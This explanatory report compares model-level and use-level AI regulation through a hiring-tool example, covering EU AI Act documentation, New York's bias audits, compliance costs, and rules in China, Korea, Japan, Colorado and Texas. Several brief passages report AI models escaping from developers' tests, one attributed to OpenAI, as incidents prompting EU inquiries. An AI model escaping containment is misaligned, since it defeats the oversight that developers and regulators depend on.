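
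Part of the fall may come from changes to the Index, since the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies that published their models' weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the Index, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be able to demand information that consumers can't, although a three-person start-up has much less bargaining power than a bank. Signatories of the EU code scored only slightly higher than other companies, and the Index came out before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking the model rules.

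The Index measures what companies publish, so it can't show what they tell customers privately. This limitation matters more now because developers increasingly share information privately, according to the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). A developer with a low score might still answer a large customer's questions well, but applicants and researchers would be no better informed.

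*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compares ten model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models) with 26 sets of ethical guidelines and earlier research on documentation. Developers mostly wrote about capability and reliability and neglected fairness and explainability, which a hiring company most needs to know about. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* analyses 500 cards on Hugging Face and argues that existing formats often fail to inform businesses about safety problems specific to open models.

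Both studies examined documents, not what businesses did with them. A better test would be to give two groups of companies the same model, give only one group full documentation, and compare the bias in the tools they build.

Even good documentation can create false confidence. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes an assessment of a real recruitment tool that scores applicants' answers to questions. The assessors mapped what information the tool used at each step and judged that the potential for discrimination against particular groups appeared low, because the tool scored each answer without any other information about the applicant. But an answer's wording can reveal someone's age or first language, and a scoring model may have learned to prefer one style. Only comparing scores across groups would show whether it had.

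### Secrets and updates

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A list of a model's known weaknesses would help a start-up protect its product, but it could also help an attacker, and details of the training data could help a competitor. Schnurr suggests publishing general facts, sharing more sensitive information under confidentiality agreements, and sending the most sensitive to a regulator or a trusted private checker. The checker could confirm that a developer had tested for bias without revealing how. This would reassure the start-up but might not help it find the cause of a particular fault.

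Schnurr notes that sending information to a regulator instead of the start-up would need new guidance, because Article 25(4) concerns what the start-up receives. To limit speculative requests, he would tie each request to a specific legal duty and allow broader requests about components that have more influence on the system's risks. The hiring start-up could then ask much more about the base model, which affects every ranking, than about a spell-checker.

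Documentation also goes out of date. Downloaded weights stay the same until the start-up changes them, but a developer can update a hosted model at any time. If the start-up tested its tool in March and the developer changed the model in May, the test results no longer describe the tool employers use in June. Signatories of the code must keep their documentation current and retain old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. But the transparency chapter sets no deadline for revising the documents and doesn't require developers to warn customers before changing a model. Advance notice, with access to the old model while customers retest, would be more useful to the start-up than an accurate document that arrives after the change.

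### Reports back to the developer

Employers will often be the first to notice when something goes wrong. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer with reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and promptly inform its provider or distributor and the authorities. The employer must report a serious incident immediately. The text doesn't require the employer to tell the developer of the base model.

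The start-up might pass the report on to the developer, or it might fix its own product and say nothing. If a hundred start-ups said nothing, the developer could go on supplying a model with a fault that all of them had found. A developer that hosts the model may notice a pattern in customers' requests, but one that published the weights depends on people reporting the fault.

Providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control, but when they use a hosted model, some of the logs relevant to a failure are on the developer's servers. Schnurr suggests that agreements should give providers access to these logs when they suspect a risk, and that suppliers should tell them about incidents found in other products that use the same model. He also proposes a common incident database, as in aviation. For hiring tools, a short description of the fault would usually be enough, and it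 would avoid sharing the applicants' personal data contained in full logs.

### Existing facts and new tests

Disclosure to customers does little to reduce the dangers that most concern supporters of frontier rules. The stranger in the hiring example wants to commit fraud, and a warning about the model's limitations won't discourage him or her. When a model breaks out of a test, there may be no customer to inform. Reports to the public and to regulators are more useful for these risks.

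The two camps are closer on ordinary uses. Even Engler, who would have freed developers of legal responsibility for high-risk products, wanted them to supply documentation. Supporters of model rules can hardly object to that. Handing over facts that the developer already has takes little work, and the start-up remains responsible for its own tool.

The disagreement returns when nobody has the relevant facts. Suppose no one has tested whether the base model favours younger applicants when it ranks CVs. If the developer must run that test, it will presumably have to run others for lending, exam marking and every other sensitive use, a burden that both Engler and Wang et al. thought unreasonable. If the start-up must run it, hundreds of small companies may repeat similar work, some of them badly. Schnurr's list of information that suppliers might share includes the results of bias assessments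 "where available", which leaves open who should test the model when no results exist.

The start-up has to test its finished tool anyway, because fine-tuning can change the result. The developer should therefore mainly have to disclose the tests it has run, the faults it knows about and the changes it makes. Requiring a new test from the developer would make sense when many customers need the same answer and can't get it themselves, for example on whether the training data contains a widely used set of test CVs.

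## Which rules can be enforced, and at what cost

A legal duty does little if no authority can tell whether companies obey it. Rules on models and rules on uses differ in how many companies an authority has to watch, what its staff need to know, how easily they can spot a breach, and how much compliance costs. Rules on models cover far fewer companies, at least for now. The other comparisons depend heavily on how legislators write the rule.

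### Dozens of models now, perhaps hundreds by 2030

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and it could not rule out another 22. The CSIS comparison of May 2026 also uses Epoch AI's estimates but lists only about 18 models above that threshold. The true number can't have fallen, so the difference must come from what each list includes and from revised estimates.

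Outsiders also disagree about individual models. Epoch AI's 2025 list put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 operations and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below, while CSIS put GPT-4.5 above and left out Opus 4. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the computation from test scores. When it tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are good enough for planning a regulator's budget, but to prove that a particular developer crossed a threshold, the regulator needs the developer's own records.

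Two forecasts suggest how fast the work could grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many citations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates the total computing power likely to be available and divides it among models of different sizes. The table combines the counts with both forecasts for the end of 2028, listing Epoch AI's first.

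| Date | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, known models | 33 | 2 |
| May 2026, known models | About 18 | 3 |
| Start of 2027, forecast | No figure | About 30 (range 10 to 80) |
| Start of 2030, forecast | No figure | More than 200 (range 61 to 528) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI's central forecast assumes that the compute used in the largest training run will keep growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030. The forecast was for about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but CSIS could list only three in May. Either the forecast was too high or developers have become more secretive. The forecasts could also be too low, because Epoch AI leaves out obscure models and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model.

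The number of companies will probably grow more slowly than the number of models. A developer with 20 models above the threshold still needs only one security programme and one whistleblower channel, so a regulator that inspects companies has less to do than one that inspects every model. Legislators could also raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. In Epoch AI's central scenario, developers would release about 11 notable models in 2030 that each took more than a tenth of the computation of the largest run. A regulator could manage that number, but older models would fall below the threshold even if they were still dangerous.

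### The AI Office's first letters

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received the requests, which covered safety, security and copyright.

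The Office has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. If the base model used by the start-up in the hiring example has a fault and the developer ignores it, the start-up can now report it to the Office, which supervises the developer.

The break-ins of the summer are harder cases. The Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. A Commission spokesman had said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in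 extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A recall would achieve little against a research model that the developer has never released.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interested groups, on its enforcement work. So far, the Office's only known steps against developers are requests for information. These show that it can find and question the companies, which is more than New York City managed with employers, but judging the answers will take more skill. In 2025 the European Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125, but this included people who fund research and promote AI. The Office now has to supervise some AI systems as well.

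### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best real-world test of a use-level rule for AI. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring and promotion tools have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares a group's success rate with that of the most successful group. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

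impact ratio for women = (40 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.8

US federal agencies use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply, though it might then face a discrimination claim under other laws.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on the first few months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct mistakes. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

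These figures don't prove that any employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software, yet only one might need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer with no audit online might therefore use no such tool, or have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, which would be a violation. An outsider can't tell which of these is true, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

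Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A year of daily fines for one violation comes to at most:

365 × $1,500 = $547,500

A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could help the plaintiffs. Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits the researchers found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below that, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The published audits therefore can't show how biased the city's hiring tools are.

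Later evidence is also discouraging. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. In the example above, if another 20 women had been rejected after leaving the question about sex blank, the true ratio would be (40 ÷ 120) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.67, but an audit that excluded them would still show 0.8.

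### Weak law or weak enforcement?

The law's problems come partly from poor enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had reviewed the bias audits publicly posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The department had not consulted the city's own technology office.

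The department accepted most of the recommendations. It has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a research division under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes should help it catch more faulty audits, but it will still have difficulty finding employers that have privately decided the law doesn't apply to them.

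The city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses software to score, rank or reject applicants, and to file any audit in a central register. Failing to declare would then be a violation. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central collection of audits. Requiring software vendors to list their customers would help too, but a state or federal legislature would have to do this because a city has little power over companies based elsewhere.

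Some breaches of model rules are easier to see than breaches of rules on use. If a developer covered by SB 53 releases a model without the required report, anyone can notice. A false computation count or a dangerous experiment inside the company is as hard to see as an employer's ranking software, perhaps harder. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments could easily observe earlier AI because known businesses used it for particular jobs, whereas the important facts about frontier models stay inside a few private companies. The first half of this claim doesn't fully fit New York's experience, because the city knew who the employers were but not which of them used the software.

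Hadfield would require developers to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose confidentially how they trained and tested them. Business customers would have to check the registration before buying, as employers check that new hires may legally work. Thousands of buyers would then help enforce the rule, which is a clever way to stretch a small regulator's resources. The government could halt a model's commercial use by suspending its registration. The rule would work best for hosted models, because a company that downloads free weights has no seller to check. Hadfield also leaves open how the rule should treat purely internal use.

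### Regulators who know the field

Supporters of use-level rules can point out that many of the necessary regulators already exist. A banking supervisor knows how lenders assess borrowers, can demand their records, and has years of cases to compare. It doesn't need to know how a lender's AI model was trained to see that the lender is turning away good borrowers. The EU AI Act makes existing financial supervisors responsible for many high-risk AI systems that banks use.

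Regulating frontier models requires people who can test them for hacking ability or judge whether a safety plan is adequate, and governments have few such people. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the FRONTIER Act would use licensed private verifiers. In September US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce, Mills reports. One expert team could examine a model that thousands of businesses use, so the shortage is less serious than it would be if every sector regulator needed such a team.

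Existing regulators lose their advantage if legislators give the job to the wrong one. New York assigned enforcement of its hiring law to a consumer agency, which could demand statistics on how an employer's software treats different groups. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has long experience with job discrimination and would know how to use those statistics, but it would normally need a complaint before it could see them. Sending audits directly to an agency that handles discrimination cases would be more useful than expecting applicants to find and interpret them.

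### A job advertisement in Texas

New York's definition was so narrow that employers could easily escape it. HB 1709, the Texas bill on risk management plans and impact assessments, used a much broader one. It defined a decision as anything that could materially affect a person's access to, or the terms of, a job, a loan or a similar good.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this could have covered a company that simply advertised a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The company might therefore have needed an impact assessment for its use of social media, and perhaps another for asking a chatbot to draft the job description. Their example is a small business, and by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that used AI, but the point still applies to a medium-sized company.

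They connect this to the researcher Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain more from a general-purpose technology by having many businesses adopt it and find new uses for it than by inventing it. If every new use needs a formal assessment, senior managers will want to approve it first. A personnel officer who could have tried a useful tool immediately may wait months or give up. A rule that applies only to a few developers wouldn't affect that officer, so Ding's argument supports model-level rules over broad rules on uses.

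There is little evidence that such rules slow adoption, because Texas never passed the bill. *Null Compliance* gives one small example from New York, where an employer said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city, in order to comply with Local Law 144. Whether this was a loss depends on how good the tools were.

Narrower drafting would solve most of the problem. A law could cover software that scores, ranks or rejects individual applicants, whether or not a person also looks at them. That would include the start-up's tool and exclude the chatbot that drafts a job description. An employer could not avoid the law by claiming that the ranking was only one factor among several. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for listed systems that only do minor or preparatory work and do not materially influence a decision, provided they do not profile people. A provider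 that relies on this exception must record its reasons, which gives an inspector something to check.

EU legislators put targeted job advertising on the high-risk list because an algorithm that shows engineering jobs mostly to young men can exclude other people before they have a chance to apply. Most of the duties fall on the provider of the advertising system, which is sensible because an employer that places one advertisement can't test the platform's algorithm.

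### The price of one high-risk system

The best-known cost figures for use-level rules come from the European Commission's April 2021 impact assessment for its proposed AI Act. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000. Verifying compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500.

lowest total = (€6,000 + €3,000) ÷ €170,000 ≈ 5%

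highest total = (€7,000 + €7,500) ÷ €170,000 ≈ 9%

The Commission based these figures on a study it had ordered from the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The researchers divided each requirement into tasks and estimated the staff time needed. They estimated that a supplier that did none of this work already would pay about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the system's cost. The Commission's figure is lower partly because it assumed suppliers would do some of the work anyway.

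Neither figure includes building a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that the Act requires of high-risk providers. The study put that at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A maker of medical devices probably has such a system already. The hiring start-up probably doesn't, so its first product could cost at least:

€29,000 + €193,000 = €222,000

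That is more than the €170,000 the tool cost. A company with ten products could spread the €193,000 across them, at about €19,000 each. People who quote €6,000 and people who warn of ruin can therefore cite the same research, because they have different companies in mind. All the figures predate ChatGPT, the Act's final text and the simpler documentation that small companies may now use. Nobody will know the real costs until businesses have to comply, which for recruitment tools will be December 2027 at the earliest.

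Deployers may pay more in total than suppliers. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost each user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. If 300 employers bought the start-up's tool, they would spend €1.5 million to €2.4 million a year on oversight between them. Some of that would pay for recruiters to read applications properly, which good employers already do.

Paperwork is a minor expense for frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a $10 million testing and reporting team would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million system. Stricter duties could cost much more. OpenAI's monitoring already uses about a fifth as much computation as the work it monitors, and a developer would lose a month of sales if a regulator delayed a release by a month.

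## How jurisdictions divide duties between developers, service providers and deployers

The burden of a rule depends on who has to follow it, and the same company can have a different role in each jurisdiction. The start-up in the hiring example is a provider in the EU and a developer in Colorado. In South Korea it is a business that uses AI, and China's rules on generative AI probably don't cover it.

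### Binding rules without a definition

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) compares rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Kenya. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official texts for rules on assessing systemic risk, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no rule, and asked outside experts to check the results.

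One review found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 22% of the individual provisions were in binding law. Of the 20 binding instruments, 15 imposed duties without defining general-purpose AI or any similar class. The five exceptions were the EU AI Act, South Korea's AI law and the decree that implements it, an Australian online safety standard, and a resolution on AI in Brazil's courts.

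A missing definition can leave a company unsure whether a rule covers its model or its product, but a rule on use may not need the definition. Brazil's 2026 election rules apply to anyone who distributes synthetic campaign material, and an election court can enforce them without deciding what a general-purpose model is. Missing definitions are therefore better evidence that most binding law regulates AI through its uses than that legislators drafted it badly.

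Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no binding rule that requires developers to evaluate their models. This is limited evidence that rules on uses work better than rules on models. The jurisdictions they studied have to govern models that foreign companies trained, so they may regulate deployment because those are the rules they can enforce. Schwab and colleagues also chose the sample deliberately, based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, and studied what the texts require, not what regulators do with them.

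### China's focus on public services

The survey left out China, which has no general AI law. Chinese agencies have instead issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI content. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, thinks a general law there is unlikely.

China's deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. They distinguish three roles:

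- The *service provider* offers the tool. It must verify users' identities, check what they enter and what the tool produces, and label content that could mislead the public.
- The *technical supporter* supplies the technology behind the tool. It shares some of the provider's duties, such as managing training data. If the tool can edit faces or voices, both must prompt users to get the consent of the person shown or heard.
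- The *user* makes or spreads content with the tool, and must not use it for anything illegal.

China's generative AI measures of August 2023 apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that only develop or use the technology internally. The provider is responsible for the content as if it had produced it, and a service that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment.

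China's rules mainly target public services because the leading regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, mainly regulates online content. Harmful text reaches the public through these services, and their providers can filter answers and suspend accounts. Offering a public service also brings duties concerning the model itself. The provider must use lawfully obtained training data and, when illegal content appears, correct the model, for example by further training.

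Under China's 2023 measures, supplying a model through a programming interface also counts as providing a service. If one company builds a public chatbot on another's hosted model, both can be providers, and the measures have no separate category for the model's developer. It is less clear whether publishing a model's weights counts as a service. The measures would probably not cover a Chinese model that escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did, though computer security laws might.

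China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law covers employers that rank applicants with their own software, even though they offer no service to the public. It lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them and refuse one that software made alone.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties under the law, which are transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader governance duties for high-impact systems. According to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, high-impact areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, student assessment, and judgments about people such as employment and loan assessments.

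The safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California. The US International Trade Administration lists further criteria, including state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. These criteria can exempt an outdated model, unlike the EU's presumption of systemic risk. The duties still don't cover an efficient model such as Kimi K2.5, which is far below the threshold.

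Judging by Schwab and colleagues' sampling criterion, no Korean company had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations by July 2026, so for now the safety duties affect only foreign developers. Eichen reports that a foreign company without a Korean address must appoint a local representative if it has revenue above 1 trillion won, AI revenue above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea.

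The Korean Act distinguishes businesses that develop and supply AI from those that offer products or services using it. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that these categories do not match the EU's providers and deployers, because an EU provider or deployer could fall into either Korean category. The start-up in the hiring example may fall into both, because it offers a product built on someone else's model but trained part of that product itself.

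Park argues that the Act was meant to protect the people whom AI affects from both developers and deployers, but that the Ministry of Science and ICT's rules changed this. The ministry's approach protects "users" from their suppliers, and users include many deployers. On that reading, an employer that uses a start-up's AI to rank job applicants is a customer whom the start-up must protect, even though the employer decides how much the ranking counts. The rejected applicant gets less attention.

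Park accepts that the change narrowed the law and was meant to reduce unnecessary compliance work, but he objects that it assigns responsibility to the wrong companies. A presidential council has since called for amendments. There has been little enforcement from which to judge the law. The Asia Business Daily reported, while the implementing decree was still a draft, that companies would have at least a year of guidance before any fines.

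Japan's 2025 AI law avoids most of these problems by imposing very few duties. It treats everyone who develops, supplies or uses AI in business as a single category and requires them to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate misuse and offer guidance, but the law has no penalties. Voluntary guidelines distinguish developers, providers and business users. Schwab and colleagues found that Japan had general AI guidance on all four subjects they examined and binding rules on none. Overlapping roles matter less when they don't determine who can be fined, but a company that ignores the guidance risks little more than damage to its reputation.

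### Colorado's two laws, and Texas

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the law required risk assessments and required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies would also have had to report known or foreseeable risks of discrimination to the attorney general, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

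None of this took effect. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

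The replacement drops the duty of care and the assessments and mainly keeps duties to inform. From 1 January 2027, the developer of a tool for hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions must give deployers documentation on the tool's uses, training data and known limitations. The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. The person can then ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a trained human to reconsider the decision, where that is "commercially reasonable".

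Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the start-up is a developer because it sells the ranking tool. The base model's developer has duties only if it intended, marketed or contracted for its model to be part of such a tool, and none if someone built the model into the tool without its actual knowledge. This is fair to a developer that publishes weights and never hears from the start-up, but it also gives developers a reason not to ask what their customers are making. The FTC's order in the Rytr case gives them the same reason.

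General chatbots fall outside the law if nobody markets or configures them for these decisions and their terms of use forbid such use. The law firm ZwillGen expects this exemption to cover most general chatbots. An employer that configured an office chatbot to rank applicants would probably lose the exemption and become a deployer. It would probably not become a developer, because the definition leaves out software that a business develops for internal purposes. In the EU, the same employer will take on a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply.

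Colorado has also decided how to divide the blame in discrimination lawsuits under state law. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the start-up 60% at fault and the employer 40%:

start-up's share = 0.6 × $100,000 = $60,000

employer's share = 0.4 × $100,000 = $40,000

Neither company can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, so a large vendor could not make its customers pay for the vendor's mistakes. But the law does not expand the cases in which each company is liable for the whole sum, so if the start-up has gone bankrupt, the applicant may collect only $40,000.

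Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The law applies to businesses of every size, but the legislature budgeted only $46,190 for the year to June 2027, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The start date may still be uncertain in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reported in May that a court order barred enforcement of the old law, and of any replacement passed in the same session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Colorado published draft rules in October. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months after the final rules before companies had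 to comply. As of 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the deadline.

Texas took a different approach after an earlier bill, HB 1709, failed. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, places mostly the same prohibitions on developers and deployers. Neither may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, to encourage self-harm or crime, or to produce child sexual abuse material. A harmful effect on one group does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. Ordinary employers don't have to write impact assessments or tell applicants about their AI tools.

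How a law divides roles matters less when it tests for intent, because each company is liable for its own intent. But such a test does not cover most biased hiring tools, because their bias is accidental. If the start-up's tool ranked older applicants lower because of its training data, nobody would have broken the Texas law. The bias alone would not violate Colorado's new law either, but an applicant would at least learn that a tool was involved and could ask for a human review.

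The table applies these laws to the hiring example, in which the base model took 1.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

| Law | Developer of the base model | Start-up that sells the ranking tool | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Provider only if it also offers a public service | Probably outside the measures | Outside the measures, but personal information law applies |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI developer, but below the threshold for safety duties | Business that uses AI, perhaps also a developer; high-impact duties | Probably a "user" whom the start-up must protect |
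| Japan, 2025 law | Must cooperate with government policy | Same | Same |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No duties unless it supplied the model for such tools | Developer: documentation and notice of changes | Deployer: notices, correction of data, human review |
| Texas, 2025 law | Must not intend a prohibited harm | Same | Same |

### Development for Congress, use for the states

American lawmakers must also divide the work between Congress and the states. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Development here means whatever a developer does or directs before deployment. States could still regulate AI after deployment and apply their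 general laws.

Representative Erin Houchin supported the draft Great American AI Act, warning of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

Seven weeks later, the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act with a narrower override. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. It would preserve state rules on deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and general laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. For example, the June draft could suspend a state law requiring developers to remove pirated books from training data, because that law would regulate development. Section 9 probably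 would not, because pirated books are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### Whether one model needs one law

The main argument for regulating development separately from use is that a company can't train a different model for each state. Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, contrasts this with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in which the US Supreme Court in 2023 upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs raised for the Californian market, but a second frontier model would cost about a billion dollars. Developers would therefore apply one state's demands everywhere, and people in other states would be subject to rules their own representatives never voted on.

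In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) make a constitutional argument about the burden state laws place on small AI developers. US courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, even if Congress hasn't legislated on the subject. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a case about California's rules for pork sold in the state, farmers could change all their farms, separate out their production for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a small AI developer has fewer options, especially if it publishes its model's weights and can't control where people use them.

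But most state duties on frontier developers don't require a different model. SB 53 mainly requires plans, reports and a channel for warnings from staff. Take Frazier's billion-dollar model, and suppose that all fifty states demanded separate reports costing $200,000 each:

fifty different models = 50 × $1 billion = $50 billion

one model and fifty reports = $1 billion + (50 × $200,000) = $1.01 billion

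The reports would add 1%. A single federal report would still be cheaper because it would avoid duplicated paperwork, but states can reduce that duplication by copying one another, as New York and Illinois largely did. Several of the largest developers also have their headquarters in California, so SB 53 partly regulates the state's own companies.

Frazier's argument is stronger for rules that change the model itself. If one state made developers remove an ability during training, customers everywhere would lose it. Schwab and colleagues describe a similar debate about the EU. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents, but the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, so companies that signed the code may follow them worldwide.

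The patchwork argument also applies to uses, which both federal proposals would leave to the states. The hiring start-up would rather sell one tool nationwide than a different version in each state. California's new rules on automated decisions and Colorado's are both due to start on 1 January 2027, but they have different triggers. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules cover only businesses above certain size thresholds, and only software that replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter with the authority to overrule the tool properly reviews every ranking, the employer falls outside California's rules but can still fall under Colorado's. A three-person company is less able to manage such differences than a frontier developer, so leaving uses to the states does little for the start-ups that Perault wants to protect.

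### Cases on both sides of the line

Fine-tuning is hard to classify as either development or use. A start-up that fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants seems to be doing development, since the training happens before any employer deploys the tool. But Colorado requires the start-up to describe that training only because the tool makes hiring decisions, so the requirement also looks like a rule on use. Under the June draft, a court might have to decide whether to classify the requirement by the use that triggers it or by the duty to describe training.

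Updates raise the same difficulty. If a developer releases a chatbot in January and retrains it in March, the retraining happens after the product is deployed but before the new version is deployed. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that distillation can mix work done in several states. They also object that under the New York bill as it then stood, a developer in another state could be liable because someone else used its model in New York, even if the model's licence prohibited that.

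One proposal is for states to regulate harmful uses within their borders, but a rule on use can still require changes to the model. Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. A developer might comply by filtering conversations in that state. If the filter failed too often, the developer would have to retrain the model, and users in every other state would get the new version.

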